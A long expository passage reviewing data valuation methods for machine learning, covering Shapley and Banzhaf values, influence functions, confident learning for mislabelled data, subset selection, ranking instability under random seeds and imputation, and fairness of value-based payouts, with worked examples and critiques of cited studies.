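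Clustering makes this worse. If the estimates are mostly random error, they form a single bell-shaped group, which clustering splits near the middle, flagging about half of the data. OpenDataVal also used logistic regression, which gives the same result each time it trains on the same data. Data Banzhaf's weights are meant for models whose results vary between runs, so they were unlikely to help much in this test.

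Data Shapley had a larger computing budget. By default, OpenDataVal samples at least 300 random orders for it, and each order can require training the model many times. Jiang and colleagues report that it was among the slowest methods.

The "influence function" in the benchmark's table also did poorly, but it compares models trained on random subsets, each containing 70% of the data, and uses no gradients. It also had only 1,000 models. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about the gradient-based influence functions of Koh and Liang. Leave-one-out did poorly for a different reason, which is that removing one of 1,000 training points will rarely change any prediction on only 100 validation records.

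### Tools that look only for wrong labels

Confident learning is a way to find wrong labels without assigning a value to any point. Northcutt and colleagues used it to find errors in MNIST and ImageNet.

1. Split the data into, say, five parts. Train on four and predict the fifth, in turn, so that every record gets predicted probabilities from a model that never saw it.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over all the records that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
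3. For each record, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold, and pick the most probable of them. If it differs from the recorded label, flag the record.

Suppose the model gives "healthy" an average probability of 0.8 across records labelled "healthy", and "disease" an average of 0.6 across records labelled "disease". The method uses these averages as thresholds. If a record labelled "healthy" has a predicted probability of 0.7 for disease and 0.3 for healthy, the method flags it because only disease reaches its threshold. If the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, neither class would reach its threshold, so the method would not flag the record even though disease has the higher probability.

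The thresholds account for a model being more confident about one class than another. They also provide a cut-off for flagging records, which a list of data values doesn't. Counting the flagged records for each pair of recorded and likely classes gives a rough estimate of, for example, how many leopards are labelled "jaguar".

Data-OOB, the valuation method that found wrong labels best in OpenDataVal, also compares a recorded label with predictions from models that did not train on that record. This makes it similar to an ordinary label checker, which weakens the argument that a single set of values can be used both for cleaning data and for paying suppliers.

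Kwon and Zou compared Data-OOB only with other valuation methods, and OpenDataVal's eleven methods do not include confident learning. These results help someone choose between valuation methods, but not between valuation and a dedicated tool such as confident learning. A fair comparison would give both the same model, the same number of records to flag and the same access to trusted labels, because most valuation methods use a clean validation set and confident learning does not need one.

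If wrong labels are the only concern, confident learning is a sensible place to start because it requires training the model about five times instead of thousands. Unlike a label checker, valuation with a validation set can also reveal correctly labelled data that harms the model, such as the Nottingham records in the UK Biobank study.

### Wrong labels that change no predictions

Finding as many wrong labels as possible is a different goal from improving the model as much as possible. Zhang and colleagues tested both goals in 2026 with nearest-neighbour classifiers. They compared a soft utility, which measures the share of the five neighbours with the correct label, and a hard utility, which measures only whether the neighbours' vote is right.

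In the first test, 5% of the labels in 12 datasets were changed and the lowest-valued points were flagged as mislabelled. Shapley values based on the soft utility averaged an F1-score of 0.33, and influence scores averaged 0.30. Banzhaf values based on the hard utility averaged 0.17, leave-one-out 0.10 and random scores 0.05. On one dataset, which records clicks on advertisements, no method scored above 0.09.

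These figures are imprecise. The researchers write that they flagged as many points as they had mislabelled, which would make precision and recall equal, but the reported recall is about twice the precision throughout. They must have flagged about twice as many points as they had mislabelled. The recall figures also fit a test with only 11 wrong labels per run, where finding one more or one fewer would change recall by 9 percentage points. The large gap between the soft and hard utilities, which appears on most of the datasets, is more credible than small differences between methods.

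In the second test, Zhang and colleagues changed the labels of the lowest-valued points to the opposite class and measured the classifier's accuracy. The methods ranked differently than in the first test. Accuracy rose significantly with the hard utility, but with the soft utility it often stayed the same after the first few changes, even though many of the changed points had been mislabelled.

Suppose one of five neighbours has a wrong label and the other four are correct. The wrong label lowers the share of matching neighbours from 100% to 80%, so the soft utility falls. The hard utility doesn't change, because the vote is four to one and the prediction is still right. Values based on the hard utility pick out points that decide close votes. Zhang and colleagues argue that experts' time is better spent on those points, because correcting an error that affects no prediction does not improve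 the model.

Some of the low-valued points that decided votes had correct labels, so changing their labels without checking would sometimes make a correct record false to gain accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also describe only one held-out set. If they used it both to calculate the values and to measure accuracy, the gains would probably be smaller on new data.

The two kinds of utility suit different projects. A firm that only wants a better classifier can ignore wrong labels that don't affect the model, but clinics that will also use the records to treat patients need to find every wrong diagnosis.

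The influence scores in this study came from the OpenDataVal package and ranked second. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues had found the package's influence scores no better than random. The settings or the software may have changed in between, but such a large reversal shows that it is risky to rank methods from a single benchmark.

### Errors that all go in one direction

Most of these tests spread errors evenly across the data. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) studied labelling bias, where errors are concentrated in one class or group. They took about 11,800 images of handwritten 4s and 9s and relabelled 20% of the 9s as 4s. They then trained a small neural network on these images and calculated how much each one had contributed to the network's mistakes on correctly labelled test images.

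At one threshold, the scores flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. That is roughly 1,070 wrong labels and 40 correct ones, so about 96% of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers knew which labels they had changed when they compared thresholds. Someone looking for unknown errors would have to choose a threshold without that information.

The method worked much less well on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues took scans that showed fluid around the lungs and relabelled 20% of them as having none. Wrong labels still tended to have more harmful scores, but many correct ones did too. For one misclassified scan, only three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels. Some of the others had odd patterns or artefacts, and may have been correctly labelled but unusual. The researchers suggest that the network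 had not fully learned to read the scans, and that calculating curvature only for its last layer, as a shortcut, made the scores less reliable.

Even for the biased errors in this study, the researchers chose at random which 9s to relabel, so for every mislabelled 9 there were about four similar ones with the right label. If an annotator reads every 9 with an open loop as a 4, there are no correctly labelled 9s of that kind to reveal the mistake.

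### Errors that annotators really made

Human mistakes were much harder for standard influence methods to find. Ye and colleagues tested several of these methods on CIFAR-10N and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100N. They measured ROC AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. LiSSA, TracIn and a newer approximation called DataInf reached only 54% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

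Using the best copy of the model from earlier in training raised LiSSA's result to 64% to 79% on CIFAR-10N, but it fell to 54% on CIFAR-100N. Finding the best copy also requires knowing which labels are wrong. Ye and colleagues' method, which first tunes the model on trusted images, reached 91% to 97%.

Their method can also suggest corrections by scoring every possible label for an image and choosing the best one. On CIFAR-10N, it chose the true label for 86% to 95% of images, compared with 5% to 19% for standard LiSSA. However, the paper compares it only with other influence methods. The obvious alternative is to classify the training images with a model tuned on trusted images and flag each image whose label differs from the prediction. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the influence formula adds.

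An earlier test used chest X-rays with natural labelling errors. Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2020), in *Data Valuation for Medical Imaging Using Shapley Value*, calculated Data Shapley values for 2,000 images used to train a model to detect pneumonia. The images came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection labelled by software that read doctors' written reports. Three radiologists then relabelled the 100 images with the lowest values, the 100 with the highest and 100 chosen at random, and the researchers took the majority opinion as correct.

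| | Lowest 100 | Random 100 | Highest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as pneumonia in the dataset | 13 | 5 | 100 |
| Wrong labels | 65 | 20 | 22 |
| Wrongly labelled as pneumonia | 13 | 4 | 22 |
| Wrongly labelled as free of pneumonia | 52 | 16 | 0 |

Checking the lowest-valued images found more than three times as many errors as checking random ones. This is better evidence that the scores are useful in practice than a test with artificially flipped labels, because the errors were real and the validation labels came from the same unreliable source.

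The 100 lowest-valued images contained only a small share of the wrong labels. If 20% of all 2,000 labels were wrong, as the random sample suggests, there were about 400 errors, and these images contained 16% of them. Zero would have been a poor cut-off for finding the rest. About 830 images had negative values, roughly twice the estimated number of errors, so deleting them all would have removed hundreds of correctly labelled images.

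The 100 highest-valued images had about as many errors as the random ones, but they were all labelled "pneumonia", and that label was especially unreliable. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier inspection in which only half of the dataset's pneumonia labels were correct. At that rate, about 50 of the 100 labels would be wrong. Only 22 were, which suggests that pneumonia labels on high-valued images are more likely to be right.

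All 22 of those mislabelled images showed some other abnormality, such as a mass in the lung. Only 10% of the training images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with half of the validation images, so the model benefited from more examples of diseased lungs. Images of other diseases apparently still helped it recognise pneumonia. A search that starts from the lowest values would reach these errors last.

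### Fine-tuning data for language models

Deng and colleagues tested whether For-Value could find wrong labels in data for models that read images and text. They turned cat and dog photographs into questions and answers and changed half the answers. They report that For-Value matched or outperformed gradient-based methods at finding the wrong answers.

This test is unusual because there are only two possible answers and half the training labels are wrong, so the labels carry no information about which answer is right. A label checker that learned only from them could do no better than guess. All the useful information must come from the valuation examples and the model's earlier training, and a large model that has already seen many cats and dogs can provide plenty. The result does not show how well the scores would work on a medical question that the model cannot already answer.

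Some of the most impressive results for language models come from a different task than finding mislabelled data. Deng et al. and Ye et al. both measured whether training examples of the same type as a validation example, such as the same kind of arithmetic problem, received the highest scores. Several methods had a ROC AUC above 99% on these tests. This is useful for choosing relevant data, but the tests don't measure whether the scores find errors, because an arithmetic problem with a wrong answer is still the right type.

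Preference data, where annotators choose the better of two answers, would be harder to check than labels of cats and dogs. Two careful people can disagree about which answer is better without either making a mistake. A low score could then reflect a minority opinion, and checking the label again would not settle which label is right.

### Rare records and rare errors

High error rates in benchmarks make the scores look more precise than they would be on cleaner data. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 records contains 300 that are correct but unusual, and a method flags 80% of those, 80% of the wrong labels and nothing else. If 20% of all labels are wrong, as in the hardest OpenDataVal tests, the method flags 1,600 wrong labels and 240 correct records, a precision of 87%. If only 1% are wrong, it flags 80 wrong labels and the same 240 correct records, and its precision drops to 25%. The method separates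 wrong labels from correct ones equally well in both cases, and its ROC AUC would be almost the same.

Ye and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. Their method's ROC AUC was about 96% for both the cleanest and the noisiest versions of the CIFAR-10N labels. Its average precision, which summarises precision over all possible cut-offs, was 95% for the noisiest labels but 80% for the cleanest.

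A project can measure this on its own data by copying part of Tang and colleagues' design. Before deleting or correcting records in bulk, it has experts relabel the lowest-valued records and a small random sample, ideally without knowing which group each record came from. The random sample estimates the overall error rate, and the error rate among the low-valued records is the precision. If the two rates are close, checking the lowest-valued records finds errors no faster than checking records at random.

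## Why the highest-valued points may not make the best training set

Data values can also help a project choose what to keep when it can buy, store or train on only part of the data. The goal is to find the subset of k training points with the highest utility, and the usual shortcut is to keep the k points with the highest values. Unlike whether a label is wrong, how much a point adds to a training set depends on the other points in it, but its data value is fixed before anyone chooses them.

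In some studies, the points with the highest Data Shapley values made a much better training set than random points, and in others they did no better. In 2024, Wang, Yang and colleagues set out to explain why the results differed in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*.

### Equal values, different best pairs

One example has three contributors and a validation set drawn equally from three sources, A, B and C. A model gets the validation records from a source right if any of its training data came from that source, and a model with no data scores zero. In the first case, each contributor has data from a different source, with contributor 1 holding data from A, contributor 2 from B and contributor 3 from C. In the second case, contributors 1 and 2 have overlapping data, both from A and B, while contributor 3 has data from C.

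| Training data from | Utility with separate data | Utility with overlapping data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone, or 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every contributor has a Shapley value of 1/3, whether the data are separate or overlap. With separate data, each contributor always adds 1/3. With overlapping data, contributor 3 still always adds 1/3, while contributors 1 and 2 each add 2/3 when they come before the other and nothing when they come after, an average of 1/3. A buyer who can afford two contributors may take any pair if the data are separate but needs contributor 3 if they overlap, and the buyer can't tell from the Shapley values which case applies.

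Wang and colleagues prove that the problem is general. They consider any rule that uses only the Shapley values to judge whether one subset is better than another, with no restrictions on the utility function. The rule has one chance of being right when the first subset is better and another when it isn't. If each is measured for the utility function that makes it lowest, the two chances add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

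The highest-valued points may not make the best training set because many utility functions share the same Shapley values. For ten training points, a utility function consists of 1,023 numbers, one for each non-empty subset, but there are only ten Shapley values. Some differences between utility functions therefore don't affect the values. For example, with three contributors, a function could give 1 to any subset with exactly one of contributors 1 and 2, and 0 to all others. Contributor 1 adds 1 if it comes before contributor 2 and subtracts 1 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is zero. The other two contributors' values are also zero. Adding a third of this function to the utilities for separate data gives the utilities for overlapping data, so both have the same Shapley values.

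This is a worst-case result, so Data Shapley may still select better than chance on a typical dataset. Any such success must come from some structure in the utility function.

An appendix extends the theorem to other semivalues, including Data Banzhaf and leave-one-out, whose weights fit together across dataset sizes. When a point joins the dataset, the old weight on each subset must equal the sum of the new weights on that subset with and without the added point. The Banzhaf values in the example are also 1/3 throughout. The extension is slightly too strong for leave-one-out, whose values do show which single point to drop. With overlapping data they are 0, 0 and 1/3, which correctly favours keeping contributor 3. They give no information about subsets that lack two or more points.

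### Why the same values can still find bad points

Data Shapley does better when some points are clearly worse than others. Suppose a dataset has clean points and bad points, and replacing a bad point with a clean one never lowers the utility, whatever else is in the training set. Wang and colleagues prove that no bad point then has a higher Shapley value than a clean one, and that the clean points together are the best subset of their size. The first result holds because the difference between a clean point's value and a bad point's is a weighted average of the gains from such replacements, so it can't be negative. The second holds because replacing bad points with clean ones turns any other subset of that size into the clean set without ever lowering the utility.

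This helps explain why Data Shapley finds wrong labels better than chance in benchmarks but can still choose poor training sets. The theorem guarantees that the highest-valued points form the best subset only when the subset is as large as the number of clean points. If 900 of 1,000 points are clean and only 100 can be used for training, the 100 highest-valued points should all be clean (ties aside), but they may be near-duplicates of each other.

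The condition fails when a bad point supplies something the clean points don't. If a training set has 50 sharp photographs of cats and none of dogs, a blurred photograph of a dog may help more than another sharp one of a cat. The high-valued chest X-rays that were wrongly labelled as pneumonia but showed other lung disease are probably a real example.

### When one ranking works for every size

Wang and colleagues also describe a class of utility functions for which the highest Shapley values give the best subset of every size. Each point has a fixed weight w(i), and the utility of a subset depends only on the total weight of its points:

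U(S) = f(w(0) + sum of w(i) over the points in S),

where w(0) is a constant and f never decreases. The function f can level off, so diminishing returns do no harm by themselves. One example is a classifier in which training points cast weighted votes on a single validation record, and the prediction is right if the votes for the correct label win.

The example with overlapping data falls outside this class. Contributor 2 would need a larger weight than contributor 3 because its data is better when each is used alone, but contributor 3 would need the larger weight because it is the better partner for contributor 1. Accuracy over a whole validation set usually falls outside the class too, because each validation record may need different weights.

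The researchers check how close a real utility function is to this class by fitting the weights and f with a small neural network. They reuse the subsets whose utilities they already calculated to estimate the Shapley values. The residual is the mean squared error on subsets left out of the fitting, divided by the variance of the utilities. A low residual suggests that ranking by value will select well. A high residual is inconclusive, because Data Shapley can also work for utility functions outside the class.

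The researchers tested both ideas mainly with logistic regression on datasets of 200 training points. With no flipped labels, the highest-valued subsets were at best slightly better than the average random subset, and far worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. With many flipped labels, the highest-valued subsets matched or beat the best random subset. The researchers scored all the subsets on the same validation set they used to calculate the values, so the results don't show how well the selected data would work on new records.

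The researchers then made 200 versions of each dataset, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped. Data Shapley selected better on versions with lower residuals. The share of flipped labels may explain much of this, since it affects both the residual and the selection. The researchers acknowledge that residuals are harder to compare between datasets from different domains, which limits their use to someone with a single dataset. (Another of their theorems bounds the residual by how closely the utilities of similar subsets agree. The bound never falls below half the variance, even for a perfectly linear utility, so it cannot confirm a good fit.)

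### Redundant data

Clean data often fall into groups of similar points, where one or two points from each group would be enough for training. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) gives an example with eight points in groups of 3, 2, 2 and 1. A model handles a group correctly if it trains on at least one of its points, and all four groups matter equally. The points in a group share its credit, so each point's Shapley value is 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 or 1 times the value of a group, respectively. Someone who keeps the four highest-valued points gets the single point and three from the groups of 2 but none from the largest group, although keeping one point from each group would have covered all four.

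If each group matters in proportion to its size, all the Shapley values are equal, and choosing the highest-valued points amounts to choosing at random. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, calculate that ten random points from a large pool split evenly into ten groups cover about 6.5 groups on average, while choosing each point with the earlier choices in mind can cover all ten. The loss is greatest when the number of points chosen is close to the number of groups. If the high values cluster in a few groups, choosing by value does worse than choosing at random.

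This finding comes from experiments with nearest-neighbour Shapley values on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Each training set had as many images as there were classes, and the model was a simple classifier trained on features from a pretrained network. The coverage method in the table chooses images one at a time so that every image in the pool is similar to a chosen one.

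| Images chosen | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: classes covered | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: classes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 54% | 6.3 | 27% | 64 |
| Highest Shapley values | 43% | 5.3 | 25% | 60 |
| Highest Shapley values in each class | 68% | 10 | 36% | 100 |
| For coverage | 78% | 9.0 | 39% | 77 |

Taking the highest values within each class repaired most of the damage without changing any value. In a related test, choosing the most typical images of each class beat the coverage method by 8 to 9 percentage points on these two datasets. Class balance works this well only if the labels match the groups that matter. Bai and Zhi also chose CIFAR-100 images using only 20 broad categories. Balancing those categories and taking the most typical images in each gave 24% accuracy on the 100 classes, compared with 42% for coverage within each category.

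More accurate values can make selection worse. Brajovic and colleagues removed the lowest-valued CIFAR-10 images, using Banzhaf values estimated from either 1,000 or 10,000 models. Both sets of values beat random removal until about half the data was gone. After that, the values from 10,000 models did much worse than random removal, while the less accurate values from 1,000 models still did slightly better than random. The errors in the less accurate values may have made the selection of images more varied.

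Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, prove a lower bound on the utility of the highest-valued points, which weakens as the data becomes more redundant. They assume that extra data never hurts and that a point never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it. A point may therefore contribute less when all the others are present than it does alone, and c is the largest fraction of its contribution that any point loses this way. The k points with the highest semivalues have at least (1 − c)² of the utility of the best k points. This is 81% if no point loses more than a tenth of its contribution, and 25% if none loses more than half. A point with an exact copy may add nothing when the copy is present, in which case c is 1 and the bound is zero.

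In small tests on eight datasets, researchers calculated the best possible order for adding points. Averaged over all subset sizes, the best existing method fell short of that order by 8% to 24%. On one dataset, random selection came closest.

### Choosing points as a set

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* responds directly to the negative theorem. It accepts that nobody can recover an arbitrary utility function from Shapley values, but argues that the utilities of real models are not arbitrary. A training point usually either helps or harms the prediction for a particular validation record, regardless of the other training data. The paper's method, NASH, therefore keeps a separate Shapley value for each validation record instead of averaging them.

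NASH adds points one at a time, each time choosing the point that most increases

sum over validation records v of −exp(−λ · T(v)),

where T(v) is the total Shapley value of the chosen points for record v, and λ is a positive constant. The exponential gives less and less credit for further help with a record that the chosen points already cover.

In the example with overlapping data, contributors 1 and 2 each have values of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for records from A, B and C. Contributor 3 has values of 0, 0 and 1. The totals are 1, 1 and 0 for contributors 1 and 2, and 1/2, 1/2 and 1 for contributors 1 and 3. Both sets of totals sum to 2, so ordinary Data Shapley can't distinguish the pairs. With λ = 1 and one record from each source, the NASH score is −1.74 for contributors 1 and 2 and −1.58 for contributors 1 and 3, so the better pair ranks higher. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because NASH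 uses more information than one value per contributor.

Computing the extra values requires no more training, because the analyst already knows which validation records each model got right. NASH beat Data Shapley and random selection at every subset size in the main tests, which included fine-tuning language models. These results measure validation accuracy, which NASH is designed to raise, so gains on new data could be smaller.

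Brajovic and colleagues also use a table of each training point's effect on each validation record, and penalise credit above a set limit for any one validation record. They ran 36 comparisons on separate test data, keeping between 5% and 30% of the training data, and their default version was the most accurate in 24. On one dataset it did slightly worse than random selection when keeping a quarter or more of the data, until they adjusted its settings.

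Influence functions have the same weakness, because the usual estimate for a group adds up its members' scores. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) add a term for each pair of examples, which lowers the score of a candidate that resembles those already chosen. When they used this method to choose instruction data for fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, it had the best results on five of seven tasks, while selection by standard influence scores did worse than random selection.

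The gains from a coverage method over random choice can be small when many examples are selected. Chi and colleagues used a coverage method to choose 10,000 of 200,000 instructions for the same language model. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 63.9%, compared with 62.8% for a random choice.

Choosing one point at a time can also miss the best set. Suppose a task has six equal parts. Contributor X covers parts 2 to 5, Y covers 1 to 3 and Z covers 4 to 6. X is the best single choice, but Y and Z are the best pair. Any method that starts with X and keeps it will miss that pair, so no single ranking can give both the best single choice and the best pair. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives a similar example in regression, where the most influential single point is not in the most influential set of three. Brajovic and colleagues avoid this by solving the problem separately for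 each budget.

Coverage also depends on what the pretrained network represents. Bai and Zhi tested this on Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. The network grouped the pictures mainly by background, so coverage methods underrepresented the rarer combinations. With 20 images, the lowest accuracy on any combination was 21% to 23% for coverage methods and 36% for random selection.

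Selecting for coverage can fail badly if nobody removes bad data first. Bai and Zhi replaced 30% of a pool of CIFAR-100 images with randomly labelled outliers, then chose 100 images for training. When they selected for coverage, 97% of the chosen images were outliers, because these were unlike anything else in the pool, and accuracy fell to 1%, no better than guessing. Choosing the most typical images avoided every outlier but gave only 23% accuracy, because many of the chosen images were alike. Keeping the more typical half of the pool and then selecting for coverage within it gave 39%.

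## How values change with random seeds, preprocessing and the performance measure

Two analysts can value the same records with the same formula and get different rankings if they train their models with different random seeds, fill in missing entries differently, or score the models with different performance measures. These differences are separate from sampling error, since they would remain even if both analysts used every subset of the records instead of a sample of subsets.

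### Random training

A neural network starts from random parameters and learns from batches in a random order, so training it twice on the same data usually produces two models that differ slightly in accuracy. This noise can change the ranking of training points by value because a single point has so little effect on accuracy.

Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and removing record i lowers expected accuracy by 0.1 points more than removing record j. If leave-one-out trains one model without each record, the random difference between the two models' accuracies has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so j wrongly gets the higher value about 44% of the time. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.05 points would require training 200 models without i and 200 without j, and averaging the accuracy of each group.

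To measure the effect of random seeds, Wang and Jia valued CIFAR-10 images five times with neural networks, changing only the seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Data Shapley and 0.856 for Data Banzhaf. With the first two methods, fewer than 10% of the points in the top half of the ranking stayed there in all five runs, compared with about 6% expected from random rankings.

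A stable ranking can still miss most of the wrong labels. In Wang and Jia's test with flipped labels, Data Banzhaf found only 22% of them in a CIFAR-10 sample, compared with 15% for Data Shapley and 9% for leave-one-out.

### The safety margin

Wang and Jia explain the difference in stability with a safety margin, the amount of noise a method can tolerate before it ranks two clearly different points in the wrong order. Point i is clearly better than point j if, at every subset size, adding i is better than adding j by at least τ, averaged over all subsets of that size that contain neither.

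Noise can change the utility of any subset. The size of the noise is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all 2^n subsets. The safety margin is the size of the smallest noise that can make two points i and j tie or swap places, taken over all pairs of points and all utility functions with a gap of at least τ.

With 10 training points, the safety margin is 5.8 times as large for Data Shapley as for leave-one-out, and 16 times as large for Data Banzhaf as for leave-one-out. With 20 points, these ratios rise to 13 for Data Shapley and 512 for Data Banzhaf. Wang and Jia prove that no semivalue has a larger safety margin than Data Banzhaf.

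Noise distorts data values most when it falls on the subsets with the most weight. In leave-one-out, the order of data points i and j depends on only two utilities, those of the full dataset without i and without j, so a small error in either can reverse their order. Data Shapley uses every subset but gives each subset size the same total weight. Each of the few very small and very large subsets therefore has a large weight, and errors in them can outweigh correct results from thousands of medium-sized subsets. Data Banzhaf gives every subset the same weight, so no small group of subsets has this much influence.

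The Banzhaf margin grows exponentially, by a factor of √2 for each extra training point. But each extra point also doubles the number of subsets, so if noise affects them all about equally, its total size grows by the same factor. Data Banzhaf can therefore tolerate roughly the same typical error per subset however large the dataset is, while the other two methods tolerate less and less as it grows. These are worst-case results, and random noise will rarely fall in the most damaging pattern.

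A weighted Banzhaf value uses random subsets that include each point with probability w. Setting w to 0.5 gives the ordinary Banzhaf value, and setting it to 1 gives leave-one-out. Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, found that settings of w other than 0.5 can give more stable data values when noise differs between small and large subsets.

To find the best w, Li and Yu assume that the noise in a subset's utility is a product of random factors, one for each training point. A point's factor has variance a if the point is absent from the subset and b if it is present, and the two factors have covariance c. The most stable semivalue then has

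w = (a − c) / (a + b − 2c).

If a = b, the noise is equally large in subsets of every size and w is 0.5, which agrees with Wang and Jia. If a = 1.1, b = 1 and c = 0.9, each added point reduces the noise variance by about 9%, and w is 2/3. The method then relies more on large subsets because their utilities are less noisy.

Real training noise may not follow this simple pattern, and Li and Yu use it mainly to show that the best weights depend on the noise. In their experiments, some weighted Banzhaf value was often the best at finding wrong labels and at giving consistent rankings, but the best w varied between datasets and settings. To choose w, an analyst would first have to estimate the noise by training some models repeatedly on the same subsets.

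### Random order and gradient scores

Gradient-based scores also change between runs. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits in two orders that were identical except that two images of the digit 1 swapped places. One of these images had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (another gradient-based method) all selected noticeably different sets of influential points when the order of the data changed.

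A score that depends on the order of the training data may still be correct for the run that produced it, because a network may learn more from the first example of a digit than from the second. But someone who deletes a point and retrains wants to know what will happen in the next run, when the order will be different.

Averaging over runs helps, but it hides how much the effect of deleting a point varies between runs. In an example from Panda and colleagues, deleting one point always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while deleting another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest. The average gain is 0.1 points for both. A team that will retrain only once may prefer the certain gain from deleting the first point, but a team that will train many models and keep the best one should delete the second.

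Panda and colleagues instead score a point by how easily a statistical test could tell models trained with it from models trained without it. Their score, μ, is the distance between the centres of two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and its sign shows the direction of the effect. A test with a 5% false alarm rate detects the point's presence about 26% of the time when μ = 1 and 91% when μ = 3.

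Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so it is approximated from the gradients at each step of a single run. Using one number assumes that training is a long series of nearly identical steps whose random effects add up to a bell curve. A data point that matters in only a tenth of runs does not fit this assumption.

### Filling in missing entries

Choices made before training starts can also change the values. Suppose some patients' blood pressure readings are missing. An analyst might drop those patients, drop the blood pressure column, fill the gaps with the average reading, or predict the missing readings from other columns.

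Naggita and LaChance compared 12 methods for handling missing entries in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*. They deleted 1%, 10% or 30% of the entries from nine complete tabular datasets, either completely at random or in a way that depended on the data. After applying each method, they valued the records with leave-one-out, Data Banzhaf and two estimates of the Shapley value.

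In one survey about contraception, dropping incomplete columns produced a different Shapley ranking from predicting the missing entries from the other columns. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.32, so the two rankings put only about two thirds of the pairs in the same order. This is a demanding comparison, since dropping columns leaves the model with fewer variables to learn from.

Filling the gaps in some patients' records changed the values of even those records with no missing entries. This happens because filling a gap in one record changes the models that the other records help to train, and so changes their contributions. An analyst who deletes low-valued records before filling the gaps may therefore discard some that would have had high values afterwards.

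Part of the disagreement may be sampling error, because two Shapley estimates from identical data also differ. But leave-one-out doesn't sample subsets, and its rankings changed a lot too. Naggita and LaChance describe the changes in rank between every pair of methods as statistically significant, but the test they cite checks whether two rankings are related. A low p-value is therefore evidence that the rankings are related, not that they differ. The size of the correlations is better evidence of instability.

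### Lower values for small classes and groups

Naggita and LaChance also examined which records are removed when a dataset is filtered by value. One dataset records whether climate simulations finished or crashed, and 91.3% of them finished. Both Shapley estimates gave the crashes lower values on average, so removing the lowest-valued records made crashes even rarer. When the researchers removed the lowest-valued 20% of records from each of the nine datasets, class balance worsened in most. Removing the highest-valued records generally did not have this effect.

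Using accuracy as the utility function probably explains much of this. A model that always predicts "finished" is right 91.3% of the time. A record of a crash makes the model predict crashes more often, which helps with fewer than a tenth of the validation records and may cause mistakes on the rest. But someone building such a model probably wants it to predict crashes.

Class-wise Shapley, which treats accuracy on a record's own class separately, gave the two classes similar values. The class balance stayed fairly steady whether the researchers removed high-valued or low-valued records.

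Balancing the labels does not protect groups that differ in something other than the label. In the contraception survey, women with many children were a small group, and one of the Shapley estimates often gave their records lower values. Class-wise Shapley could also give groups quite different values, because balancing the labels does not balance the number of children.

The size of a group in the validation set affects its members' values. If a record raises accuracy by 10 percentage points for a group that makes up 2% of the validation set, overall accuracy rises by only 0.2 points. The same improvement for a group that makes up half of the validation set would add 5 points. Scarcity in the training data can raise a record's value, since the first record from a group may improve the model far more than the five-hundredth. Small groups therefore don't always get low values, and the results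 varied with the dataset and the valuation method.

Low values would shrink a small group's share of the data and reduce its members' pay. These people would earn less because the validation set contains few others like them, even if their records are accurate and hard to replace. Naggita and LaChance conclude that leave-one-out and Shapley values are unsuitable as a direct basis for fair pay.

The DValCard is a proposed documentation card that anyone who uses data values would publish. It has six parts: an introduction, a flowchart that shows when the valuation takes place, a description of the data, the valuation method, the results, and a statement on ethics and recommended uses. In a sample card for 1,600 records of handwritten digits, deleting the lowest-valued 20% removed a disproportionate number of 3s, 4s, 5s and 6s and reduced accuracy. The card includes a recommendation against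 using the values for that purpose.

Such a card would let a contributor see, for example, that the analyst dropped incomplete columns, and ask for the values under another method. It wouldn't make the values more stable, and nobody is obliged to publish one.

### Three choices that move payouts

After fixing the data and the final model, an analyst must still decide how to score each subset. Diehl and Wilson varied three of the decisions this involves, one at a time, on three classification and two regression tasks.

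Changing the cut-off for tiny subsets could move the median credit record's payout by about five times the average payout. For some credit records, the change was as large as 15 times the average.

These figures can look large because the average is small. If helpful and harmful records nearly cancel out, the total gain is small compared with the individual values, so a change of five average payouts may reflect only a tiny change in accuracy. But if a scheme divides revenue in proportion to value, contributors' payments would still change by the full amount.

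The second decision was how to scale the score. Squared error and its square root always rank models in the same order, but they give different marginal contributions. Suppose a hospital predicts how long patients will stay. The typical error is 10 days with no data, 2 days with clinic A's data, 5 days with clinic B's and 1 day with both. If the score is the typical error, the Shapley values split $100 into about $67 for A and $33 for B. If it is the squared error, A gets about $61 and B $39, even though the hospital would deploy the same model in both cases.

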